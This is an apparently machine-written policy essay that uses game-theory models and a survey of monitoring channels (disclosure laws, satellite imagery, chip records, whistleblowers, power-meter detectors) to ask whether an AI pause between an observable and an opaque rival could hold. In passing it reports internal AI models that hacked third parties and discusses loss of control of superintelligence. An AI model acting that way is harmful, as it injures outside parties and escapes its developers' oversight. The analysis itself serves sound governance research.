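# Whether an AI pause can hold when one rival is easy to watch and the other is not

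## The problem of a pause between rivals who are not equally visible

An AI pause is a halt to advances in the capability of frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Existing systems keep running, and safety research may continue. The idea drew wide attention in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training new models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) says this was because none of them could be confident that the others would follow.

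Some of the people who would have to carry out a pause say they would like one if their rivals also paused. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if every other big AI company were willing to join. "I think so," he answered, as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). On a different panel, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said he would prefer that too. But Amodei added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement", a remark that Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* also records.

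Amodei agreed to a slower pace and Hassabis to a halt, though people often confuse these two answers. In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. On 6 December, he said that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low", and added "but we should try".

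The same worry has led the US government to reject a pause. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September 2026, as quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. He also said that if China pulled away in AI, nothing else would matter, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). The Center for American Progress points out that his refusal depends on a prediction about China. If he came to expect that China would pause, he might reconsider.

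By November the two governments had at least agreed to talk. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a planned dialogue on "superintelligence", with shared testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. The channel would help with accidents but do little for a pause, because alerts are voluntary and a government secretly breaking a pause would not send one.

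Anthropic sets out its condition for pausing most fully in *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that it published in June 2026. If systems existed for checking what other developers were doing, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that this is far off. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose inputs, and a developer that secretly continued while the rest paused could take the lead. They say even detectability, a lower standard than verifiability, is much harder to achieve for AI than for other technologies.

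A laboratory can pause alone. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI and Anthropic suspended training on new models in July 2026, after internal models had hacked third parties, and largely resumed once they strengthened their safeguards. But Favaro and Clark think a lone pause achieves much less than a joint one, since it mostly changes who is ahead.

### Two parties, two settings

In all of these statements, the rivals are interchangeable, and each must see that the other has stopped. In practice, one is often much easier to see. Here, A is the transparent party, whose compliance outsiders can check quickly and cheaply, and B is the opaque party, whose compliance they can check only slowly, expensively or not at all. The labels don't imply that A is more honest, since B may be fully complying with the pause and still be unable to show it.

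In one setting, A and B are companies. A has duties to disclose, whether imposed by law or taken on voluntarily. Anthropic, for instance, has committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, the first step in Amodei's September plan, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. B is a competitor that has no such duties and wants none. A government with authority over both companies could in principle compel B to allow outside scrutiny, but the law can also obstruct a pause. Felstead warns that American courts might treat an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products as an illegal restriction of output, and that the features that make a pause work, such as commitments, notification and verification, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed.

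In the other setting, A is an open state, with a free press, independent courts and companies that face lawsuits and legislative hearings, and B is a closed one. No higher authority governs them. The United States and China are the obvious pair, but they fit this description less well than they seem to. Chinese laboratories publish many of their models for anyone to download, while the Trump administration has kept secret the framework under which it reviews American models before release. A published model, however, is evidence about a training run that has ended and reveals little about what is running now.

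Suspicion also runs in both directions, and being the more open society does not seem to earn the United States automatic trust. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster asked why the United States should not first investigate its own companies and submit them to third-party audits. Many observers took the post as a signal of Beijing's terms. The Center for American Progress suspects that Chinese leaders fear an uncontrollable model from a hurried American laboratory more than one from a Chinese laboratory.

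### Four outcomes

Each party can pause or advance, which gives four outcomes. If both pause, the outcome is a joint pause. If both advance, it is a joint race. If B advances in secret while A keeps the pause and never responds, B achieves an unanswered breakout. The fourth outcome is the same with the parties reversed. The table gives each party's payoff, a single number for how good the outcome is for that party, taking into account the danger, the cost and its strategic position.

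| | B pauses | B advances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A pauses** | Joint pause: A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | B's unanswered breakout: A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |
| **A advances** | A's unanswered breakout: A gets 3.2, B gets 0.6 | Joint race: A gets 1.0, B gets 1.0 |

The four numbers come from the baseline example in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of a pause between two countries. Gan chose them as illustrations rather than estimating them, and nobody has measured how much a government would value control of advanced AI. For now, the important points are the order of the numbers and that they are the same for A and B. Any difference in how the two behave must then come from something other than what they want.

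If A pauses, B gets 2.5 by pausing and 3.2 by advancing. If A advances, B gets 0.6 by pausing and 1.0 by advancing. B therefore does better by advancing whatever A does, and the same is true for A. So both advance and get 1.0 each, when they could have had 2.5 each by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does best by advancing while the other pauses, though both prefer pausing together to advancing together.

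An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The joint race is an equilibrium because a party that stopped by itself would see its payoff drop from 1.0 to 0.6. The joint pause is not, because either party could raise its payoff from 2.5 to 3.2 by advancing while the other paused. A promise to pause doesn't change these payoffs, so even if both sides signed in good faith, each would still gain by advancing.

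A party may advance out of temptation or fear. Temptation is the 0.7 it gains by advancing against a rival that has paused, and fear is the 0.4 it saves by advancing against a rival that is advancing too. Bessent's argument is about fear. He said that the United States could not risk being the one that stopped, but did not say that it would exploit a Chinese pause.

Suppose now that temptation disappears but fear stays, because both governments come to believe that any further advance is dangerous enough to cut the value of a breakout from 3.2 to 2.0. The other numbers stay the same. B now prefers to pause if A pauses, since 2.5 is more than 2.0, but still prefers to advance if A advances. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to pause if it is confident that the other will too. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, the joint pause and the joint race, and which one the parties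 reach depends on what they expect of each other. With these numbers, a party should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above about 44 per cent, the point at which both choices have the same expected value. Below that, even a party that sincerely wants a joint pause will race.

Hassabis and Amodei said they would slow down if the others did. Taken at their word, they were describing an assurance game, although Transformer called the Davos predicament a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would welcome everybody else's pause and then carry on. Favaro and Clark describe elements of both games, since they expect that Anthropic would keep a verified pause but also think the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Public statements cannot show which game the companies are playing, because a company that planned to cheat would also have every reason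 to say it would slow down if the others did.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would wipe out both, and they note that the model may also apply to states. When the risk is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does, but when the risk is relatively high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. So the same two parties can start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and move into something like an assurance game as the technology grows more dangerous, and they may disagree about whether that shift has happened.

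### What visibility changes

B gets the 3.2 in the table only if A does not respond to its breakout. If A discovers the breakout in time and restarts its own programme, the two are back in a joint race and B gets 1.0. Compared with the 2.5 it would get by complying, B gains 0.7 if it gets away with cheating and loses 1.5 if it does not. A high enough chance of discovery can therefore make the joint pause an equilibrium, even though B would still gain from an unanswered breakout. Gan finds that the joint race remains an equilibrium too, so each party still has to expect the other to pause.

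A's ability to see B restrains B. A's own openness restrains A and reassures B that it will not end up with 0.6 if it pauses. In the unequal pair, B therefore has plenty of reassurance but little to deter it, and A is in the opposite position. Making A more transparent would reassure B further, but it is much less clear whether it would do anything for A.

Calling A more "observable" than B can mean at least three things, and a pause can fail on any of them.

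One problem is whether anyone would detect cheating at all. If B, the less visible rival, can train a model without leaving any trace that A can detect, A's patience makes no difference, because no evidence will appear. A would see no sign of cheating whether B complied or cheated well, which is why Anthropic's demand that each laboratory verify a stop requires more than the absence of such signs.

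The speed of detection also matters, because a discovery helps only if A can still act on it. Gan gives an example in which the party that is behind starts cheating a year into a two-year pause and, 8.6 months later, draws level with its rival, which has kept to the pause. If the rival discovers the cheating after ten months, it has already lost its lead. Two parties that are equally certain to be found out eventually may therefore face very different prospects, if only one can get what it wants from cheating before it is discovered.

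The last factor is how often an innocent party comes under suspicion. Serving customers, safety research and capability research all use the same chips, as Gan notes, and a pause permits the first two. A might see one of B's data centres running at full load and mistake it for a forbidden training run, when B was only serving its customers. If A restarts and B follows, each side's payoff falls from 2.5 to 1.0 even though neither cheated. Gan excludes this possibility by assuming that every finding is true. The assumption is a reasonable way to isolate what deterrence requires the parties to give up, but it leaves out a danger that falls mostly on B, since A can usually clear its name quickly and B cannot.

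These properties trade off against each other. If A acted on weaker signs, it would detect more real breakouts, and sooner, but it would also accuse an innocent B more often. Waiting for proof would spare an innocent B, but the proof might come after a breakout had succeeded. If A knows only that B is "hard to observe", it cannot tell which of these mistakes it is about to make.

Catching a cheat is also a different problem from learning that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh study the second problem. In their model, a firm that stops cannot start again, so there is no secret restart to detect, and the problem is the delay before the other firm learns of the stop. A real pause between A and B has both problems, because either party can restart.

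Such a pause raises three questions. Does unequal visibility make a breakout worthwhile for B, the hidden side, when the same breakout would not be for A? Does it cause mistrust even when both sides comply, because A cannot see that B has stopped and B knows this? And can A compensate by disclosing more on its own, or does a pause need inspections inside B?

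## Finding out what each side can see of the other

To work out whether a pause would hold, A and B each need to know what they would notice if the other kept training, and how soon. Satellites, state regulators and unhappy employees detect quite different things, and a report that reaches a regulator in New York may never reach anyone in Beijing. Calling America open and China closed is therefore not enough to establish what each side would notice.

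One way to find out is to make a two-column table, with what B can learn about A in one column and what A can learn about B in the other, and fill it in one channel at a time. Each entry should record who gets the information and how late it arrives, and should separate capability from compliance. Capability is what a party has built, or could build with the chips it owns, and compliance is whether it has really stopped. Outsiders often know a lot about a rival's capability but almost nothing about its compliance.

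### Disclosure laws and company filings

If A is the open party, the clearest sign of its openness should be what the law makes it disclose. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey compares the frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois law also starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The New York act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has already opened registration, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce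 RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

The New York act requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new model. But the report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*), so a laboratory that trains a model and keeps it for internal use does not have to publish one. A laboratory breaking out of a pause would keep its model internal in the same way.

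State officials see more. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the official text of the law's reporting section, requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law firm Wiley says in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that these summaries are due every three months. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and state whether it was associated with internal use. An official might learn from these reports that a laboratory has a powerful unreleased model.

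A's rival would not see the reports that AI companies file with New York and California. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's legislators removed internal-use risk assessments from the public part of SB 53 and made summaries of them confidential, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Under the code section that Counsel Stack reproduces, California officials may forward incident and whistleblower reports to the federal government after considering trade secrets and national security. The permitted recipients don't include competitors or foreign governments.

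B therefore learns about A's released models on the day of release, and little else. One part of the New York act could do more for a pause. Under the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, and must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. If A wrote its pause into that framework, B would learn within a month of any open decision to drop it, and secret training would break the law. The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

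These state laws may not last, because a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would override them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance because it would displace so much state law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary companion to its AI Act, has much the same gap as the American laws. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report around the time they put a model on the market, and the public sees at most a summary. The AI Act itself requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations. This is one of the few legal duties triggered by training rather than release. But it applies only to models meant for the European market, and a party breaking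 a pause would be unlikely to plan a release there.

Listed companies also report to investors. The quarterly accounts of Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, show what it spends on equipment, but no rule makes it list its training runs. A listed company that falsely told investors it had stopped training could face a fraud claim. Investor reporting also covers Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, because its shares are listed in New York and Hong Kong. China also requires companies to register most public generative AI services with the Cyberspace Administration, which publishes lists of them. Like the American transparency reports, those filings concern what a company offers to the public.

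### Data centres and electricity

Outsiders are much better at finding and measuring buildings. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds large data centres through news reports and satellite images, then estimates their size from permits and company disclosures, as its *Methodology* describes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, most are recognisable by their chillers because these are so large.

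Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the output of a single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough to run some 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely largely on one image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This is weak evidence for a threshold, but it fits their finding that a site of about 1 megawatt can use the same chillers as a hospital or a hotel.

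Satellite images show A and B almost equally well, because a satellite needs no permission from the country below. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates 199,000 at a Google site in Nebraska and projects 904,000 later the same year. Large sites take so long to build that an outsider can often see new capacity coming a year or more ahead.

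But none of this shows what the chips are doing. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the Omaha site's user but marks the entry "speculative". It acknowledges on its website that even a perfect analysis of a building can leave outsiders "in the dark about who uses it", in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. If researchers cannot tell which company uses a data centre, they have little hope of telling whether that company is training a forbidden model there.

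Paper records help with Chinese sites more than one might expect. In 2025 Bloomberg drew on investment approvals, tenders and corporate filings to report on plans for data centres in western China that would use 115,000 Nvidia chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Bloomberg also spoke to people familiar with US government investigations into smuggled chips, and none of them had known of the build-out, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Nvidia objected that asking for restricted chips on a web page is very different from running a data centre, but the filings did reveal an intention to build one.

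### Chip supply records

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so sales records ought to show who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace about 78 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the company that owned them, but its catalogue of large facilities accounted for only 15 per cent. An investigator may therefore know that a company owns a million chips without knowing which buildings they are in.

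The gaps matter more on B's side, because some of its chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half of the median estimate is not publicly documented. Evidence also comes late, as when C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, described in September 2026 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached Hong Kong and China through other Asian countries, some of them as early as 2023.

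Sales records for other data-centre equipment could fill part of the gap. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), point out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and that suppliers' documents could help to reveal hidden sites. But all supply records show only capability, and only roughly. They can't settle whether China can concentrate enough compute in one laboratory to match American capabilities. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that this matters more than how many AI accelerators each country has. It estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million.

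### Staff and whistleblowers

Anyone who works on a secret training run knows that the pause has been broken. Staff can therefore say directly whether their side is complying, while a photograph of a building gives only indirect evidence. A is far more exposed to such disclosures than B.

Staff at American AI companies do speak up. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research, according to a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. In November, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI each had internal models far stronger than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubted these could be released safely. A company with hundreds of employees willing to speak up would have trouble secretly breaking out of a pause, though a small, carefully chosen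 team might manage it.

The law only partly protects these employees. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but legislators removed contractors from its coverage, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. IFP wants Congress to protect whistleblowers nationwide. In China, an engineer who told foreign reporters about a secret government-backed run could be prosecuted under the state-secrets law. An American who exposed a classified programme could also be prosecuted under American law, and either government would probably classify a breakout.

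Departures are a weaker sign, because a group of researchers who leave their jobs or stop publishing may have joined either a secret project or a start-up. Koopmanschap and Barten list monitoring researchers' employment as one way to look for hidden facilities, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats covert projects as one of four targets for its 28 ways of checking limits on research. A tip from staff might come within days or never, and nobody can say how long it would take.

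### Published models

B is often easier to observe when it comes to published models, because outsiders can download and examine many Chinese ones. Recorded Future, a security company, found in 2025 that users inside and outside China were adopting these models. The leading American laboratories mostly sell access instead, so outsiders can test their models but not examine the internals.

Downloading a model doesn't let anyone confirm what its maker says about how it was trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, said it had used only H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. In his 2025 *Written Testimony* to a congressional committee, Allen asked whether DeepSeek had lied, because his industry sources described large-scale smuggling of the more powerful H100 by early 2024. He didn't prove that it had, but his doubt shows how little people in Washington trust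 a Chinese company's own account.

If Axios is right about Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models, a rival that judged either company by its public models would underestimate it. If A stopped training today with a strong model unreleased and began selling it six months later, B would see A's public capability jump during the pause and could not tell whether A had finished the model beforehand. A would have the same problem if B released a model it had held back. Even an honest release can therefore look like a breach unless both sides record what they already have on the day the pause begins.

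### Intelligence services

Spies and intercepted communications could reveal both a rival's AI capabilities and whether it is complying with a pause. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart think that human sources, from spies to official interviews, could be ready in under a year to help verify an agreement, and note that signals intelligence is already in use. Public sources do not show how well either works against AI projects. IFP recommends that American agencies collect better intelligence on foreign AI development and develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's help, which suggests that it considers current efforts inadequate.

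China may well be able to see more of American work than the United States can see of China's. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) mentions American concern that China steals intellectual property by hacking, and an intelligence service that can steal designs can presumably also learn whether work has stopped. Beijing could then know more about an American laboratory's compliance than the American public does. Companies can't lawfully do the same, so a laboratory in A's position would have to hope that its government was watching B and would share what it found.

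### How much computing power could stay hidden

The best-known estimate of a secret project's compute comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown called Plan A. In one branch, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. That is 0.25% of the world's total of about 200 million, and 0.5% of the compute that goes to AI research.

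The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute (an 80 per cent interval) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median was about 1.5 million when the scenario came out, three times the figure in that branch, and does not account for the chance that the United States would discover the project later. The authors think the United States would very likely discover a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but they are less sure of this than of their other conclusions. They say that team members had different intuitions and that they remain substantially uncertain.

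The range assumes that Washington carries out the plan competently and that both governments control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centres. Under those conditions they could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text. He reports the project's calculation that the remaining 1.5 per cent would take more than a decade to give its owner a decisive advantage. Today, without such access, outsiders can name the owner of 78 per cent of chips and identify the buildings that hold 15 per cent.

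Starting from present conditions, Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, or about 5 per cent of the world's stock. They take this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They also judge that nobody could rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government were trying to hide it, though the upper end would be hard to conceal. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to see more than open research suggests.

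Epoch AI's smuggling figures make the 2029 scenario look optimistic as a guide to a pause signed now. Its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents already exceeds the 500,000 in the scenario, and the world's stock of chips is far smaller now than it would be in 2029. The estimate is roughly 3 per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, although the units don't match exactly. Many of the smuggled chips are probably doing ordinary commercial work rather than running in secret laboratories, but investigators would have to find them to confirm that.

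Whether 500,000 chips is a lot depends on what they can train. That is two and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for the Omaha site, and about a fifth of the 2.5 million that Epoch AI thought the largest training run might need within two years if trends held. On one site, the chips would draw about 650 megawatts, based on Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, and would be very hard to miss. But as algorithms improve, the same capability needs fewer chips, so a cap of 1.5 per cent on hidden compute would reassure A less each year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail before other kinds of control do.

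The published range is for a Chinese project. One commenter in the online discussion of *AI 2040* pointed out that both governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders have.

### How Washington and Beijing see each other

American distrust of Chinese disclosure rests on cases such as DeepSeek's account of its chips and on the record of smuggling. Another problem is that Beijing, according to Asia Society, has no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. If the Chinese government said its laboratories had stopped, Washington would have to ask how well Beijing itself could check.

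Beijing has made the opposite complaint. The state broadcaster's September post implied that Chinese officials are not satisfied with what American companies volunteer, and they have grounds for this. According to Asia Society, an executive order of June 2026 has American agencies use a classified benchmark to decide which models need special scrutiny. Chinese officials therefore cannot know the threshold. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. In June, administration officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main source of expertise in testing frontier models, to pause publication of its evaluations. Asia Society adds that the centre cannot control releases and that its arrangements with the laboratories are voluntary. Washington would therefore also struggle to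 vouch for its own companies.

The labels "transparent" and "opaque" are therefore only partly accurate. A's and B's data centres are about equally visible, and B is often more open with its published models. A is easier to watch mainly through its staff and its press, which are among the few sources that can show whether a party has stopped. If A and B were companies under one government, the confidential reports to regulators would be another source, but only if B were large enough to have to file them.

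The table rates each channel for the two-state case, with the United States as A and China as B.

| Channel | B's view of A | A's view of B | What it reveals | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure laws | Good for released models, poor for internal ones | Fair for public services, poor for internal models | Capability; compliance only if a published framework includes the pause | Day of release; up to 30 days for a changed framework |
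| Securities filings | Fair | Fair for listed companies, poor for the rest | Spending, so neither directly | Up to several months |
| Data centres and power | Good above about 10 megawatts | Good above about 10 megawatts | Capability | Often visible before completion |
| Chip supply records | Fair | Fair for legal sales, poor for smuggled chips | Capability | Months to years |
| Staff and whistleblowers | Fair; poor for classified work | Poor | Compliance, sometimes capability | Days to never |
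| Published models | Fair: outsiders can test them | Good: outsiders can often download them | Capability from a finished training run | Months after training |
| Intelligence services | Unknown, possibly good | Unknown, probably uneven | Both | Unknown |

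## Calculating whether the hidden side gains by cheating

A's limited ability to observe B weakens deterrence only if B would want to cheat when it could do so unseen. In the running example it would, because B gets 3.2 from an unanswered breakout and only 2.5 from a joint pause. But Gan chose those payoffs to illustrate a prisoner's dilemma, and others who have modelled the race think a government might not exploit a rival's restraint even if it could.

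### Whether B would want to cheat

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), makes the pessimistic case. It models two countries, one of which will certainly be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that skimps on safety. A country that accelerates while its rival keeps the baseline pace is more likely to build AGI first. But if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c, from accidents, misuse and war.

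Let x be the chance that the slower country still arrives first. The two are in a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (value of first place − value of second place) > c.

Suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 4, and the slower country has a 30 per cent chance of arriving first. Accelerating raises a country's chance of arriving first by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the shared cost, c, is 1, a country will accelerate even when it is sure its rival will hold back. If c is 2, it will hold back too. Abraham and colleagues call this second case a coordination game, which here has the same structure as the assurance game. But if its rival is already accelerating, a country bears c either way, so it gains by accelerating too. This follows from their assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which they list as one that future work could change.

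Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a more hopeful result for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They assume, as they think the case for racing must, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. They argue that racing would then be dangerous even for the likely winner. Its rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat any army would be disastrous if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could use it to overthrow their own government.

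Katzke and Futerman give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but their text only makes sense if the racer gets it.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is more than one in nine, or about 11 per cent, compared with 44 per cent in the earlier assurance game. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

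The result depends heavily on the lone racer getting a payoff of only 2. A government that trusted its engineers to control the system, and its security services to hide it, would value a decisive military advantage at much more than that. A state that only wants to survive can also end up racing, as Katzke and Futerman's example shows. The United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one at 5 per cent, but to lower its estimate that far it would have to know something about what China was doing.

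Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out how bad losing control would have to be before restraint served a state's own interest. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and measure the cost of losing control against it. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. A state whose rival pauses should pause as well if the cost is at least

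(W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (the rival's chance of winning if both pause) − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the winner takes everything, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. For two equal rivals with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6, meaning that losing control has to be about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If that ratio is above about 8.9, a state should pause even while its rival races. Between the two values, the rivals are in an assurance game.

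Unequal rivals can reach a worse outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose A is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and the harm from losing control is set at 2. A does best to pause whatever B does, because it will probably win anyway and racing only adds danger. B does best to race, because racing against a cautious leader is its only real chance of winning. B would not pause alongside A unless the harm were about 3.6. If B is also the side that is hard to watch, it has a motive to cheat and can hide it.

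Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and they cite expert statements, new safety institutes and opinion polls. But the polls surveyed Americans, and A needs to know what B's leaders think.

All three models compare what a side would gain by racing alone with the extra danger it would bring on itself. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different levels of danger, which nobody has measured well. None of them matches the pause in question exactly. The baseline country in Abraham and colleagues' model keeps building, and a state that pauses in Roussel and colleagues' model can still win. If A stops completely, B probably has more to gain by continuing than these models suggest. B may not want to cheat, but A would be unwise to rely on that.

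### Dodge and Hochberg's case against a treaty

In July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argued that the United States would obey an AI treaty because American law would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Because China is behind in models and chips, they argue, it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up.

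That is a claim about willingness to comply. They also make a claim about visibility: the things that matter in AI, such as computing time, model weights, engineers and electricity, are not "amenable to inspections or ceilings". Their conclusion needs both claims. If B wanted to cheat but expected A to find out in time, it would comply out of self-interest. If nobody could check on B but B had no wish to cheat, A would be anxious but no worse off.

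Dodge and Hochberg support the first claim with China's record on trade agreements, Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of nuclear treaties. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but two of the three concern other governments, and Dodge and Hochberg offer no direct evidence that China plans to break an AI agreement. Their point about China being behind is stronger, because it fits the case that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

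Dodge and Hochberg are also too confident about the United States. Courts can hold a private laboratory to a treaty, but the main thing stopping a government from secretly breaking one would be the likelihood that an employee or a journalist would expose it. So part of what they describe as American obedience is due to the country being easy to watch.

Their claim about visibility does not fit a pause very well. They point out that the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign, with nothing for an inspector to count. That is a good objection to a treaty that restricts how people use AI, but a pause restricts training, which takes many chips and can last for months. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, rates the monitoring of training compute as "moderately transparent", partly because an agreement could require data centre owners to produce usage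 logs.

An inspector with a power meter on site could probably detect training quite well. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that reads a site's power use in five-minute stretches. It recognised training in at least three-quarters of those stretches against most of the ways an operator might disguise a run, so a run lasting days or months would have little chance of escaping detection. However, the hardware tests used a single chip, and four of the disguises never ran on hardware.

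The meter has to be inside the right building, and Dodge and Hochberg have a better case on this point. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. They think inspectors could keep control of known facilities even if dangerous training came to need much less compute, because inspectors could shut a facility down as a last resort. Inspections can also help a little with hidden sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests checking the design of declared data centres for concealed rooms full of chips, as nuclear inspectors do with the buildings they inspect. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide, but they concede that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this.

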